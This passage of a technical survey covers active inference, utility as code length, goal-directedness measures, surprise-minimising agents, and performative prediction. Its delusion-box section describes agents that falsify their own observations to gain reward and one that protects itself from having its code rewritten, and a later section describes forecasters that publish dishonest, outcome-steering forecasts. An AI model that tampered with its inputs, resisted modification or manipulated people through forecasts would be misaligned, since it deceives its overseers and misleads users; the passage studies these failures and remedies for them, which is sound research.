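Q(x|π) is the agent's belief about the hidden state before the future observation, and Q(x|o) is its belief afterwards. The average of log2 Q(x|o) − log2 Q(x|π) is the *information gain*, the expected change in the agent's beliefs. The expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain.

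Active inference uses the expected free energy. Its supporters see an advantage in the formula making agents curious, since designers of other learning systems often add an exploration bonus by hand. They usually justify the formula by arguing that a creature which minimises free energy must expect to continue doing so, and will therefore choose policies with low free energy. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't settle which formula to use. They consider the free energy of the future a more natural extension, because it keeps the form of F and remains an upper bound on the expected code length of the observations under p̃. The expected free energy is usually a lower bound, and an agent can reduce a lower bound without reducing the code length itself. It rewards information only because a term for information gain has been subtracted from the free energy of the future.

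Each formula splits into a term for the desired observations and a term for information:

Free energy of the future = −E[log2 p̃(o|x)] + information gain

Expected free energy = −E[log2 p̃(o)] − information gain

The agent minimises the total, so the plus sign penalises information and the minus sign rewards it. Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent using the free energy of the future pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

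They also propose a third formula, the *free energy of the expected future*, which is the KL divergence of p̃ from the forecast, taken over observations and hidden states together. It contains the same reward for information as the expected free energy. When the observation is already known, it reduces to F, so an agent could use one formula for both perceiving and planning. It also makes explicit that the agent needs two models. The biased model, which represents the agent's preferences, exaggerates the chance of getting what the agent wants, so the agent forecasts with an unbiased one.

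A small example shows the effect of the signs. A prize lies behind the left or the right door with equal probability. The agent can open a letter that names the door, or look out of the window and see rain or sun with equal probability. It has no preference among these four observations, so p̃ gives each a probability of 1/4 and a code length of two bits. In each sum, the first number is the term for desired observations and the second is the information gain about the prize.

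| Formula | Open the letter | Look out of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Expected code length under p̃ | 2 | 2 |
| Free energy of the future | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Expected free energy | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The agent prefers the letter only if it minimises the expected free energy. In the free energy of the future, the letter's information gain adds one bit, but the letter's words also take one bit less to encode for someone who knows where the prize is, so the two effects cancel. They always cancel when the agent updates its beliefs correctly and p̃ agrees with those beliefs about how observations relate to hidden states. The formula then equals the expected code length and neither rewards nor penalises information. Millidge and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that the formula discourages exploration, holds if the first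 term doesn't offset the information gain. For instance, if p̃ treated the letter's words as unrelated to the prize, the letter's total would be 2 + 1 = 3 bits and the agent would look out of the window.

The third formula is also neutral here. Millidge and colleagues expect agents that use it to explore just as agents that use the expected free energy do, because the information term is identical. But they note that the first term favours unpredictable observations, and in this case the uncertainty about the weather counts exactly as much as the letter's information.

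None of these formulas accounts for how the letter helps the agent choose a door. An agent that wants the prize and plans two steps ahead will open the letter without any bonus, because reading it raises the agent's chance of choosing the correct door from 50% to 100%. The formulas treat each time step separately, and Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled account of exploration would have to connect the steps.

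### One criterion for perception and action

Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, does without expected free energy altogether. The agent uses a *hidden Markov model*, in which each state of the world depends only on the state before it and produces an observation. Kenny treats future states and observations as unknowns on the same footing as past states. The agent looks for beliefs about all of them that have the smallest KL divergence from its model, among beliefs simple enough to compute. This divergence divides at the present moment into two parts. The part for the past is exactly the variational free energy of the observations so far. The part for the future is related to an expected free energy by

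divergence = expected free energy − entropy of the future observations.

Kenny calculates the expected free energy in this equation without the usual approximations, and it has the same form as Millidge and colleagues' free energy of the future. In the example of the letter and the window, it is 2 bits for both actions. Subtracting the observations' one bit of entropy leaves a divergence of 1 bit for both.

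Kenny shows that getting from there to the standard formula requires two approximations. One assumes that future observations will not change the agent's beliefs about hidden states, which is an odd assumption to use in deriving a term that rewards the agent for changing those beliefs. Kenny's own criterion tends to increase the information gain but doesn't guarantee an increase, because the term for desired observations changes at the same time.

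The agent still needs a source of preferences. Kenny's agent plans by picking the policy whose forecast diverges least from a *preference distribution* over states. In a more elaborate version, the agent's model generates its own sequences of actions, without a separate preference distribution. But the designer has to train that model on suitable data to make the agent end up in the preferred states, so the preferences enter through the choice of data.

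### Coding outcomes with a target model

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) bases an account of optimisation on the biased model p̃ alone. Wentworth scores futures with a *target model*, a probability distribution that represents the outcomes an agent steers towards rather than the ones it expects. For example, a target model might give high probability to there being a house on a certain plot. Its code then has short codewords for states of the world with a house and long ones for states with piles of timber, so a builder who turns the timber into a house shortens the description of the world. In a review of the post, Leon Lang points out that Wentworth's agent changes the world to fit the model, which reverses ordinary machine learning, where training changes the model to fit the data.

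Minimising this expected code length is the same as maximising expected utility. Let u(x) be any utility function over a finite set of outcomes, and define the target model as

P(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ 2^(u(x)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The codeword for x then has length −log2 P(x) = log2 Z − u(x), and averaging over the forecast gives

expected code length = log2 Z − expected utility.

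Z is the same whatever the agent does, so the action with the shortest expected code also has the highest expected utility. Conversely, any target model that gives every outcome nonzero probability defines a utility function, u(x) = log2 P(x).

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Then Z = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, the target probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the codewords take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. The expected code length under a forecast is the forecast's entropy plus its KL divergence from the target.

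| Option | Expected utility | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Even gamble between 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| A sure 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The target's own probabilities | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |

The sure 1 and the gamble tie, as they should, because the gamble is one bit less predictable but one bit closer to the target.

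The last two rows show that "making the world look like the target" is a slightly misleading description. Matching the target exactly gives an expected code length of 1.38 bits, but a sure 2 gives only 0.81, because the expected length is shortest when the outcome with the shortest codeword happens every time. An agent that minimised the KL divergence alone would choose the last row, and would take the gamble over the sure 1. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, uses this difference to classify theories of exploration. "Evidence" objectives, like Wentworth's, favour outcomes that are probable under the target, while "divergence" objectives, like Kenny's, try to match the target's distribution. Kenny also suggests measuring the divergence in the opposite direction when planning, because this is easier to compute. With the target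 above, every sure outcome would then have an infinite divergence, since the target gives some probability to outcomes that the forecast rules out.

The scale of the utilities matters for divergence objectives too. Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change what an agent that maximises expected utility chooses. But it raises the target probability of the best outcome from 57% to 99.9%, so an agent that matches the target gets the best outcome nearly every time.

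Wentworth reconciles the two objectives by including more in the description of the outcome. Suppose someone flips the coin and records the result whichever option the agent chooses, and the agent decides only whether its payoff depends on the result. The sure 1 and the gamble now both have one bit of entropy. The target treats heads and tails as equally likely, which adds one bit to every codeword, so both options have a code length of 2.81 bits and a KL divergence of 1.81. How well an option matches the target therefore depends on how much of the world the description includes, although the ranking by total code length stays the same.

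Wentworth suspected that Friston had had the same idea. Matt MacDermott confirmed this in a comment, noting that Wentworth's expected code length is the first term of the expected free energy, −E[log2 p̃(o)]. Friston often builds p̃ from a utility function with the same exponential formula. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore maximises expected utility plus a bonus for information. *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* (2023) uses this equivalence in describing an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

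### What the bits measure

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that many utility functions have no upper limit. If each additional paperclip is worth as much as the last, no outcome is best, but a code length can't fall below zero, so some outcome must have the shortest codeword. Wentworth's answer is to start with a limit and then raise it. If at most ten paperclips are possible and each is worth one unit of utility, a world with none takes about 11 bits and a world with ten takes about one. If a thousand are possible, a world with none takes about 1,001 bits. Each paperclip saves one bit in both cases. As the limit rises, every code length grows without bound, but the differences between them stay fixed, and the agent needs only the differences. (Very bad outcomes cause no such trouble, since they just get probabilities close to zero.)

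This preserves the ranking of outcomes, but no sender could use the code. It only restates the original utility function in different units, with each paperclip worth one bit.

Another commenter, localdeity, described a person who is easy to please. Specifying the state of the world takes 100 bits, and the person dislikes a random quarter of the states and is equally happy with all the others. Specifying one of the acceptable states still takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying this person narrows down the world by only 0.42 bits. Wentworth regarded this as an advantage of the measure, because it shows that the person has a large target to hit and that other agents would give up little by letting the person have it. He added that the size of a change in utility means nothing on its own, since multiplying a utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences unchanged. localdeity replied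 that the bad states might be mildly unpleasant or catastrophic, and that this difference is real once there are other outcomes to compare them with.

Code lengths under the target model do reflect the difference. If acceptable states have a utility of 0 and bad ones −100, the codewords for bad states are 100 bits longer. Moving from a randomly chosen world to an acceptable one then saves 25 bits on average, 0.42 from lower entropy and the rest from lower KL divergence. localdeity's objection therefore counts against Wentworth's introductory description of optimisation as reducing the number of possible states, but not against the equivalence with expected utility.

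Neither number measures effort. localdeity gives the example of a wall with ten rows of ten holes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column and a third in the top row. Each goal picks out one of about 17 trillion arrangements, which takes 44 bits, but filling the top row takes far more work. Wentworth answered that lifting the rocks uses energy that could have served other purposes, and that a description of the whole world would include this loss. This explains why the top row is a worse choice for someone who could use the energy elsewhere, but it doesn't make bits a measure of work. localdeity pointed out that a robot might spend the same energy turning one enormous die or a thousand small ones. Specifying which face is up takes 2.6 bits for the single die and nearly 2,600 for the thousand.

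### Why even a rock can be optimal

In Wentworth's account, one model is an outside observer's forecast and the other is a target describing where the world is heading, so neither has to be inside the agent. Wentworth accepts that there may not even be an optimiser.

It follows that any behaviour is optimal for some target. If the target model gives a probability of nearly 1 to a rock lying still, the rock's expected code length is almost zero, and no other behaviour would be better. A target that gives every outcome the same probability also works, because every behaviour is then equally good. Lying still is even optimal for a normal goal if we assume, as the dogmatic prior does, that any movement would lead to disaster. *AGI safety from first principles* makes this objection to utility functions in general. Practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so learning that a system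 maximises one doesn't help to predict what it will do.

Wentworth also wants an optimiser to improve the outcome from many starting points. If the goal is to lie in one particular spot, a rock on flat ground fails this test, because it stays wherever someone moves it. But a ball in a bowl passes if the goal is to be at the bottom, because it rolls back there from any side. Wentworth hopes to prove that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof, which he said would be a major advance that Wentworth had not yet achieved.

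The objection about the rock is serious if we can choose the target after seeing the behaviour, just as a code written after seeing the data can compress anything. If the target is fixed beforehand, such as a house on the plot, the rock scores badly. Wentworth's equivalence still holds for agents whose goals are known, but it can't identify which things are agents.

One remedy is to restrict the goals in advance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well an agent's choices fit the assumption that it is pursuing a known utility function, or one from a chosen class. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes this as prediction, so that a decision is goal-directed to the extent that the supposed goal predicts it. The result depends on the class, because a class containing every utility function would include one that predicts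 a rock's behavior perfectly.

Jessica Taylor (2025), in *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, objects to fixing the goal at all. Calling a paperclip-making machine stupid because it produces few staples would be a mistake. Taylor thinks the Legg-Hutter score has a similar flaw, because it counts only reward and so gives a low score to a capable agent that cares about something else. Taylor suggests calling an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a paperclip maker and a staple maker would both try to harness the energy of stars.

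This definition excludes the rock, but it makes intelligence depend partly on what the agent wants. Taylor notes that a very impatient agent would neglect to gather energy, and that one whose goal was to die as soon as possible would hardly gather any. Such an agent might pursue its goal very intelligently and still get a low score. The definition may also rate simple organisms too highly. Algae harness sunlight over much of the planet and multiply wherever they can, which would serve many goals.

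### Charging for the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, allows any goal but charges for describing it. In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has a *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g bits if one can find a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy that does at least as well as π has a complexity of at least

K(U) + D(ζ) + g.

D(ζ) is the number of bits by which the beliefs depart from the universal prior. For a given goal and beliefs, g is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, minus the bits counted for the goal and the beliefs. The score of π is the highest g over all choices of goal and beliefs.

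The measure can also be interpreted in terms of luck. Solomonoff's method of drawing programs by coin flips produces a policy of complexity k with probability roughly 2^(−k). The complexity of the simplest policy that does as well as π is therefore about −log2 of the chance that a randomly drawn policy does as well. If that chance is 1 in 2^200, and the goal and beliefs together take 50 bits to describe, g is about 200 − 50 = 150.

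The rock now scores almost zero. "Do nothing" might be a five-bit program, and the rock's policy always does as well as itself, so g can't exceed five for any goal. A machine that makes a million random left or right twitches from a stored list scores no better, even though its policy takes about a million bits to describe. A goal that only this list satisfies has to contain the list, so the goal's complexity cancels the policy's. With a simpler goal, a simpler policy would do just as well. A policy scores high only if it is much harder to describe than the goal that explains it.

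That condition is hard to meet if only program length counts. Suppose the goal is to enter the only 200-bit key that a checking program accepts, and stating this goal takes 50 bits. The key looks random, but "try every key until one works" is a program only slightly longer than the goal, so g is close to zero. Kosoy's first version therefore also counted memory and the logarithm of computing time. Searching through 2^200 keys then adds about as much complexity as storing 200 bits. If there is no quicker way to find the key, entering it takes a policy of complexity 200 or more, and an agent that does so scores about 150 bits.

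Kosoy later noticed that the version without a penalty for computation also makes sense, because the universal prior is uncomputable even though it is a mixture of computable hypotheses. An agent that plans perfectly under this prior can do better than every computable policy. When it does, no program matches it and g is infinite. Only policies that no computer can run can therefore get a perfect score, and the version that penalizes computation is better for comparing ordinary programs, however skilful they are.

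The choice of reference machine matters much less here than it does for the Legg-Hutter score. Changing the machine changes g by at most a constant, as it does K, whereas the dogmatic machine could make AIXI's behaviour nearly worthless. The same policies have an infinite g on every machine. For real systems, the constant could still be larger than the difference in g between two agents.

Kosoy left open how hard g is to calculate, even for someone who has the agent's full program. The length-only version contains K, so no program can compute it in general. The version that also counts computing resources still requires a search over goals, beliefs and rival policies.

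The measure also doesn't necessarily identify what an agent wants, because the same actions can be best for two different goals. Kosoy considers this acceptable if the purpose is to help the agent, since a helper who pursues one goal will serve the other equally well when the same actions are best for both. Kosoy conjectured that this holds for all sufficiently intelligent agents, so that if two goals both give a policy a high enough g, the best policy for one should be nearly the best for the other. Kosoy later thought the conjecture was false as stated, although another version might be true.

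## Agents that make their own inputs easy to predict

A forecaster can shorten its code by improving its model or by changing what it has to forecast. Suppose a weather forecaster lives in a town where it rains on half of all days, at random. No model can average less than one bit per day. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, the forecaster needs only 0.08 bits per day, with a model that takes no skill to find. Moving to the desert therefore improves the score more than studying the town's weather could. This can't happen in Solomonoff's setting, but it can whenever an agent chooses its own surroundings.

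### The dark room

Friston's theory requires an organism to keep its free energy low, which also keeps its *surprise* low. Surprise here is the code length of the organism's observations under its own model. Critics have asked why animals don't then find a dark corner and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this question as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

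Friston replies that the critics have confused entropy with surprise. The signal in a dark room hardly varies, so its entropy is low. But surprise also depends on the organism's model, and an animal whose model predicts rich, stimulating surroundings will find the dark room surprising and leave. Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000 at any moment, and each of eight meadow scenes a probability of about 1/8. A moment in the dark then takes about 10 bits to encode, and a moment in the meadow about 3. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 99%, a moment in the same dark room takes about 0.01 bits. Friston notes that such animals exist and stay in caves.

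*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore calls the problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". Its examples of animals' expectations include innate aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar. But this reply works only if experience doesn't change these expectations. After a thousand moments in the dark, an ordinary learner would start to predict darkness, and the room would stop being surprising. An expectation that experience never changes works like a preference, as do the target models in the previous section.

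Thornton worries that the theory doesn't specify how an agent assigns probabilities. In Thornton's example, four camera robots, each acting to reduce its own surprise, are filming a football match when a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot models light falling on solid objects. It assigns pink a fairly low probability, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. The second models only the statistics of the image, in which blobs are normal, so it does nothing. The third expects texture everywhere, so it wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth models football matches, works out that there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

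Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy, and that each environment has only one such model. Clark doubts this, since a wood contains many species and it's unclear what would make one of them the optimal inhabitant. The answer doesn't work well for the robots either. The second robot does well by Friston's standard because the blob hardly surprises it, but a designer would apply a different standard and reject it for filming badly.

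### Expectations that fit any behaviour

Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger, the obvious reason to leave a dark room, would not drive a person out if people acted only to reduce prediction error. Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict because it grows steadily until the person dies, and a person who predicted it correctly would have no reason to move.

Sun and Firestone accept that Friston's answer explains why people leave a dark room, but object that it would explain any other behaviour equally well. If people leave because they predict that they don't linger in dark rooms, then they dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute from the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and the linguist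 Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner's answer was that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that no behaviour could contradict it, and Sun and Firestone think the same of self-prediction.

Acting on predictions also raises a difficulty. A thirsty person who predicts drinking but isn't drinking can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier. Making "I drink when I'm thirsty" impossible to revise would rule out the second option, but the prediction would fail for people on a religious fast or a hunger strike, and adding an exception for each case turns it into a description of what people do.

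Two groups published answers. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say that organisms make optimistic predictions and hold them with different degrees of confidence, or *precision*. The prediction of adequate blood sugar is innate and very precise, so it persists through a famine and keeps the animal foraging. Other predictions change with experience, as when a child who expects to be brilliant at maths learns that they are not. In a hunger striker, a social expectation has temporarily become more precise than the bodily one. Van de Cruys and colleagues consider the theory testable once researchers have specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, because everything else must then follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

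This would answer the charge of triviality if researchers could measure the precisions before they saw the behaviour. The letter's best evidence that they can is that placebo pain relief varies when experimenters change people's confidence that relief will come. The letter gives no comparable measurement for charity or dancing.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent which minimises prediction error over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will accept some surprise now by leaving the dark room. They base this on expected free energy, and say that its reward for information arises naturally from the mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, from earlier that year, in which Millidge and two of the same co-authors traced the reward to a subtracted term. Seth and colleagues concede that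 their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, but they regard the free energy principle as a framework that produces testable hypotheses and cannot itself be tested.

Sun and Firestone's reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), describes a dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. All of a person's predictions about their body would come true there, yet hardly anyone would stay. If the explanation is that people also predict friends and mountain hikes, the theory has brought desires back in, because a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what someone wants, which for a hermit would be a day alone.

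They add a problem about pessimism. A person who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash and ask friends to help. If predictions caused people to fulfil them, this person would drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, would pour the drinks. They also object to Seth and colleagues that nobody has said whether the long period is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. In addition, people replay favourite songs from which they have nothing left to learn, and some terminally ill patients take a last exciting trip.

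Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, agrees with Sun and Firestone and also questions the efficiency of these theories, in which the higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their predictions. Someone who opens the front door and finds an elephant has to revise their predictions a great deal. If the error signal carries one bit, this takes many rounds of guessing, and if it carries enough detail to identify the elephant, it uses as much capacity as a plain description would. Klein accepts that more limited predictive models of vision and movement succeed.

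The dispute about the brain is unresolved, but surprise is a poor measure of intelligence whichever side is right. The cave animal, with 0.01 bits of surprise per moment, scores better than everything that lives in the meadow.

### Learners that minimise surprise

The 2012 conversation ends with Thornton hoping that computer simulations will settle the matter. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to minimise surprise in video games and simulated robots. In the basic version, the agent fits a simple probability model p to the states it has met so far in the current episode. Its reward for reaching a new state s is log p(s), the negative of the state's code length, so familiar states give the highest reward. The agent also receives the model's parameters as input, so it can learn that a surprising move can increase its total reward if it leads to a long run of familiar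 states.

In Tetris, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, although it never received the game's score. A growing pile of blocks produces boards that the agent hasn't seen before, while clearing rows brings back familiar ones. Two novelty-seeking learners kept building new patterns, and their play got worse. In the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and one on a moving treadmill learned to jump forward.

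In another game, enemies chase the agent through a house with a safe room, and the doors are in different places each time. The trained agent accepts more surprise early on, while it looks for the doors, so that it has much less later. This is the long-term behaviour that Seth and colleagues describe. But SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the safe room, so Berseth and colleagues had to add a bonus for visiting new places.

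All of these environments are unstable, so an agent that doesn't act sensibly is often surprised. To measure this instability, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by a random player, a novelty-seeking learner and SMiRL. The last column adds the two differences, and a negative total indicates an unstable game.

| Game | Novelty-seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Total |
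|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Random play in Tetris already produces about as much variety as a novelty-seeking agent can find, and reducing that variety takes skill. In Berzerk, random play produces little variety, so SMiRL has almost nothing to gain by reducing it. Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games for this reason, and they note that it may find a trivial policy in a static world.

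The results therefore depend on the designers having left out any dark room. With a pause button, the Tetris agent could get a familiar screen without clearing any rows. The results also depend on what the designers let the agent observe. A Doom player that couldn't see fireballs would have no reason to dodge them.

SMiRL also illustrates Friston's reply on a small scale. When Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's record in advance with a Tetris board they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern, the agent tried to build that pattern. The expectations the researchers had supplied then served as the agent's goals.

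### The delusion box

SMiRL's agents could change their observations only by changing the game. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider agents that can alter their observations directly. Each observation reaches the agent through a *delusion box*. The agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action on the world and a program for the box. The program can pass the observation on unchanged or replace it with any other observation the agent chooses.

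They compare four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward over a fixed number of future steps | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of correct predictions of its next observation over a fixed number of steps | Yes |
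| Knowledge-seeking | How much of its prior belief about environments the evidence has ruled out by a fixed future step | Not consistently |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent believes with probability P that the box exists, and could earn an average reward of r without using it if it does. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), since the agent can earn at most 1 per step if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), so an agent that could earn 0.5 without the box uses it once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists. The goal-seeking agent programs the box to display whatever observations count as success, if this is quicker than achieving the goal.

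The argument about the prediction-seeking agent uses the error bound for universal prediction. An agent makes roughly −log2(p) mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability p. Suppose all environments with a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 2^(−20), and the true environment among them has 2^(−500). The agent needs about 20 mistakes to become convinced that there is a box, but up to about 500 to learn how the rest of the world works. After the first 20, it can program the box to output endless zeros and never make another mistake.

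In this example, the box prevents at most about 480 mistakes, because Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs and an agent that predicts without the box eventually stops making errors too. If the environment included a fair coin, that agent would keep getting about half the flips wrong, and the box's advantage would keep growing.

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward and can still see everything else, whereas the prediction-seeking agent has to replace all of its observations, which leaves it blind to its environment. This matters in Ring and Orseau's second version, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. If the environment turned the prediction-seeking agent into a simple program that leaves the box open, the agent's run of correct predictions would end. It therefore has a reason to protect itself, but it can't watch for danger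 without making prediction errors.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a row of zeros that it chose itself. Every environment with a box would have shown it the same zeros, so they rule out none of these environments, and the probability of the remaining environments can't fall below 2^(−20). By observing the world, the agent can lower that probability towards 2^(−500). This argument applies to an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and Ring and Orseau expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. The argument doesn't rule out occasional use of the box.

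Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments". Hibbard (2012) remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments for the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard's repair starts from an everyday observation. His dogs are out of sight and silent, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the state of the dogs, which he infers using a mental model, and a film of happy dogs would be no substitute.

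An agent can do the same in two steps. It first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h, by maximising P(h|q) · 2^(−length of q). This is the two-part MDL rule in another notation. It then computes its utility from the model's internal states z, weighted by how probable they are given the history:

u(h) = Σ P(z|h, q) · u_q(h, z).

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment works like a lamp that a fair coin sets to on or off every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the lamp's next state. It sees the lamp through a camera, and can replace the camera's picture with one of its own. An agent that watches the lamp can predict three steps out of four correctly and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875.

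| Utility depends on | Watch the lamp | Replace the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent can make the picture match its bet every time if its utility depends on the picture, but if its utility depends on the modelled lamp, replacing the picture only leaves it guessing. The agent can learn that the lamp is separate from the picture by replacing the picture for a step or two and then stopping. The picture returns to its earlier state, so something other than the picture must have stored that state.

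The agent has an incentive to keep observing because the coin is random. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would place no extra value on further observations. The two examples are also not a general proof.

The designer has to specify the utility before the agent has learned its model. A specification such as "John Smith is healthy" is useful only if the finished model contains something the agent can identify as John Smith and as health. It may not, and Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in arbitrary environments. Hibbard argues that it should work in the physical world, because designers already know a good deal about what is there.

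The agent's model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. He argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than self-delusion. But an error about the agent's own sensors could still lead to self-delusion. If the model treated the picture and the lamp as one thing, the agent would think that replacing the picture changed the lamp.

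Even with the repair, prediction fails as a goal, since an agent that aimed only to predict correctly would still choose the box. Hibbard's agent predicts well because it needs to know the state of the lamp, and its utility depends on the bet.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a predictor that cannot act physically can influence its data if people react to the predictions it publishes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict, which can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers may choose that road and congest it.

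Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, but a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because depositors then rush to withdraw their money. A forecaster could honestly publish either one, since each gives the correct probability once people have read it. But the expected code length is 0.47 bits for the first forecast and only 0.08 bits for the second, so a forecaster who cares only about minimizing code length will publish the second.

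It is harder to show that this happens in practice. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how the price in a prediction market could make an election result more likely, as journalists, donors and campaigns adjust to it. The price can also make the result less likely, if supporters of the favourite stay at home or the other side mobilises. According to the paper, researchers don't yet have the natural experiments or statistical methods needed to separate the effect of the price from that of other news.

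In self-defeating cases, there may be no correct forecast to publish. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 50%, and crowd onto it otherwise, any single number is wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can still be calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasts say. Here the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. There would be a jam on every 49% day and on no 51% day, but jams would occur on about half of all days, which matches the forecasts if both are treated as "about 50%".

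Such a forecast is of no use to a driver. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test of this kind and explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when a different forecast would have been more accurate by steering people towards a predictable result. Calibration therefore doesn't reward steering or guarantee an informative forecast.

Ordinary scoring rules can reward a forecast that the forecaster knows to be false. A *proper* scoring rule, such as code length, gives the best expected score to an honest report if the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the best-scoring report is dishonest even though exactly one honest report exists. Suppose an event's probability starts at 50% and moves nine-tenths of the way to the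 forecast. The only honest forecast is 50%, which has an expected code length of one bit. A forecast of 90% is wrong, because it raises the probability only to 86%, but its expected code length is 0.60 bits.

One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome for each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that conditioning on the right variables ensures that a correct forecast exists, but that ordinary proper scoring rules still generally fail to elicit it.

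*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains one such failure with an example from earlier work. A decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected loss is one bit. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B, where an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.81 bits. The false forecast for A is never scored because nobody tries A.

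Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action then improves every forecast equally, so no forecaster gains from it. If action A has a 50% chance of success, and one forecaster reports this honestly while the other claims 20%, a decision-maker who acts on the more hopeful report chooses A. The dishonest forecaster then needs an average of 1.32 bits to encode the outcome and the honest one needs 1.00, so the dishonest one loses by 0.32 bits. In a toy environment, training on this competitive score improved both the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

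Hudson's main result assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that a single decision-maker's action determines which forecasts count. In a bank run, thousands of depositors each react to the published number, so the forecasters would have to condition their forecasts on what the depositors do as a group.

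## Agents rewarded for surprise or for compression progress

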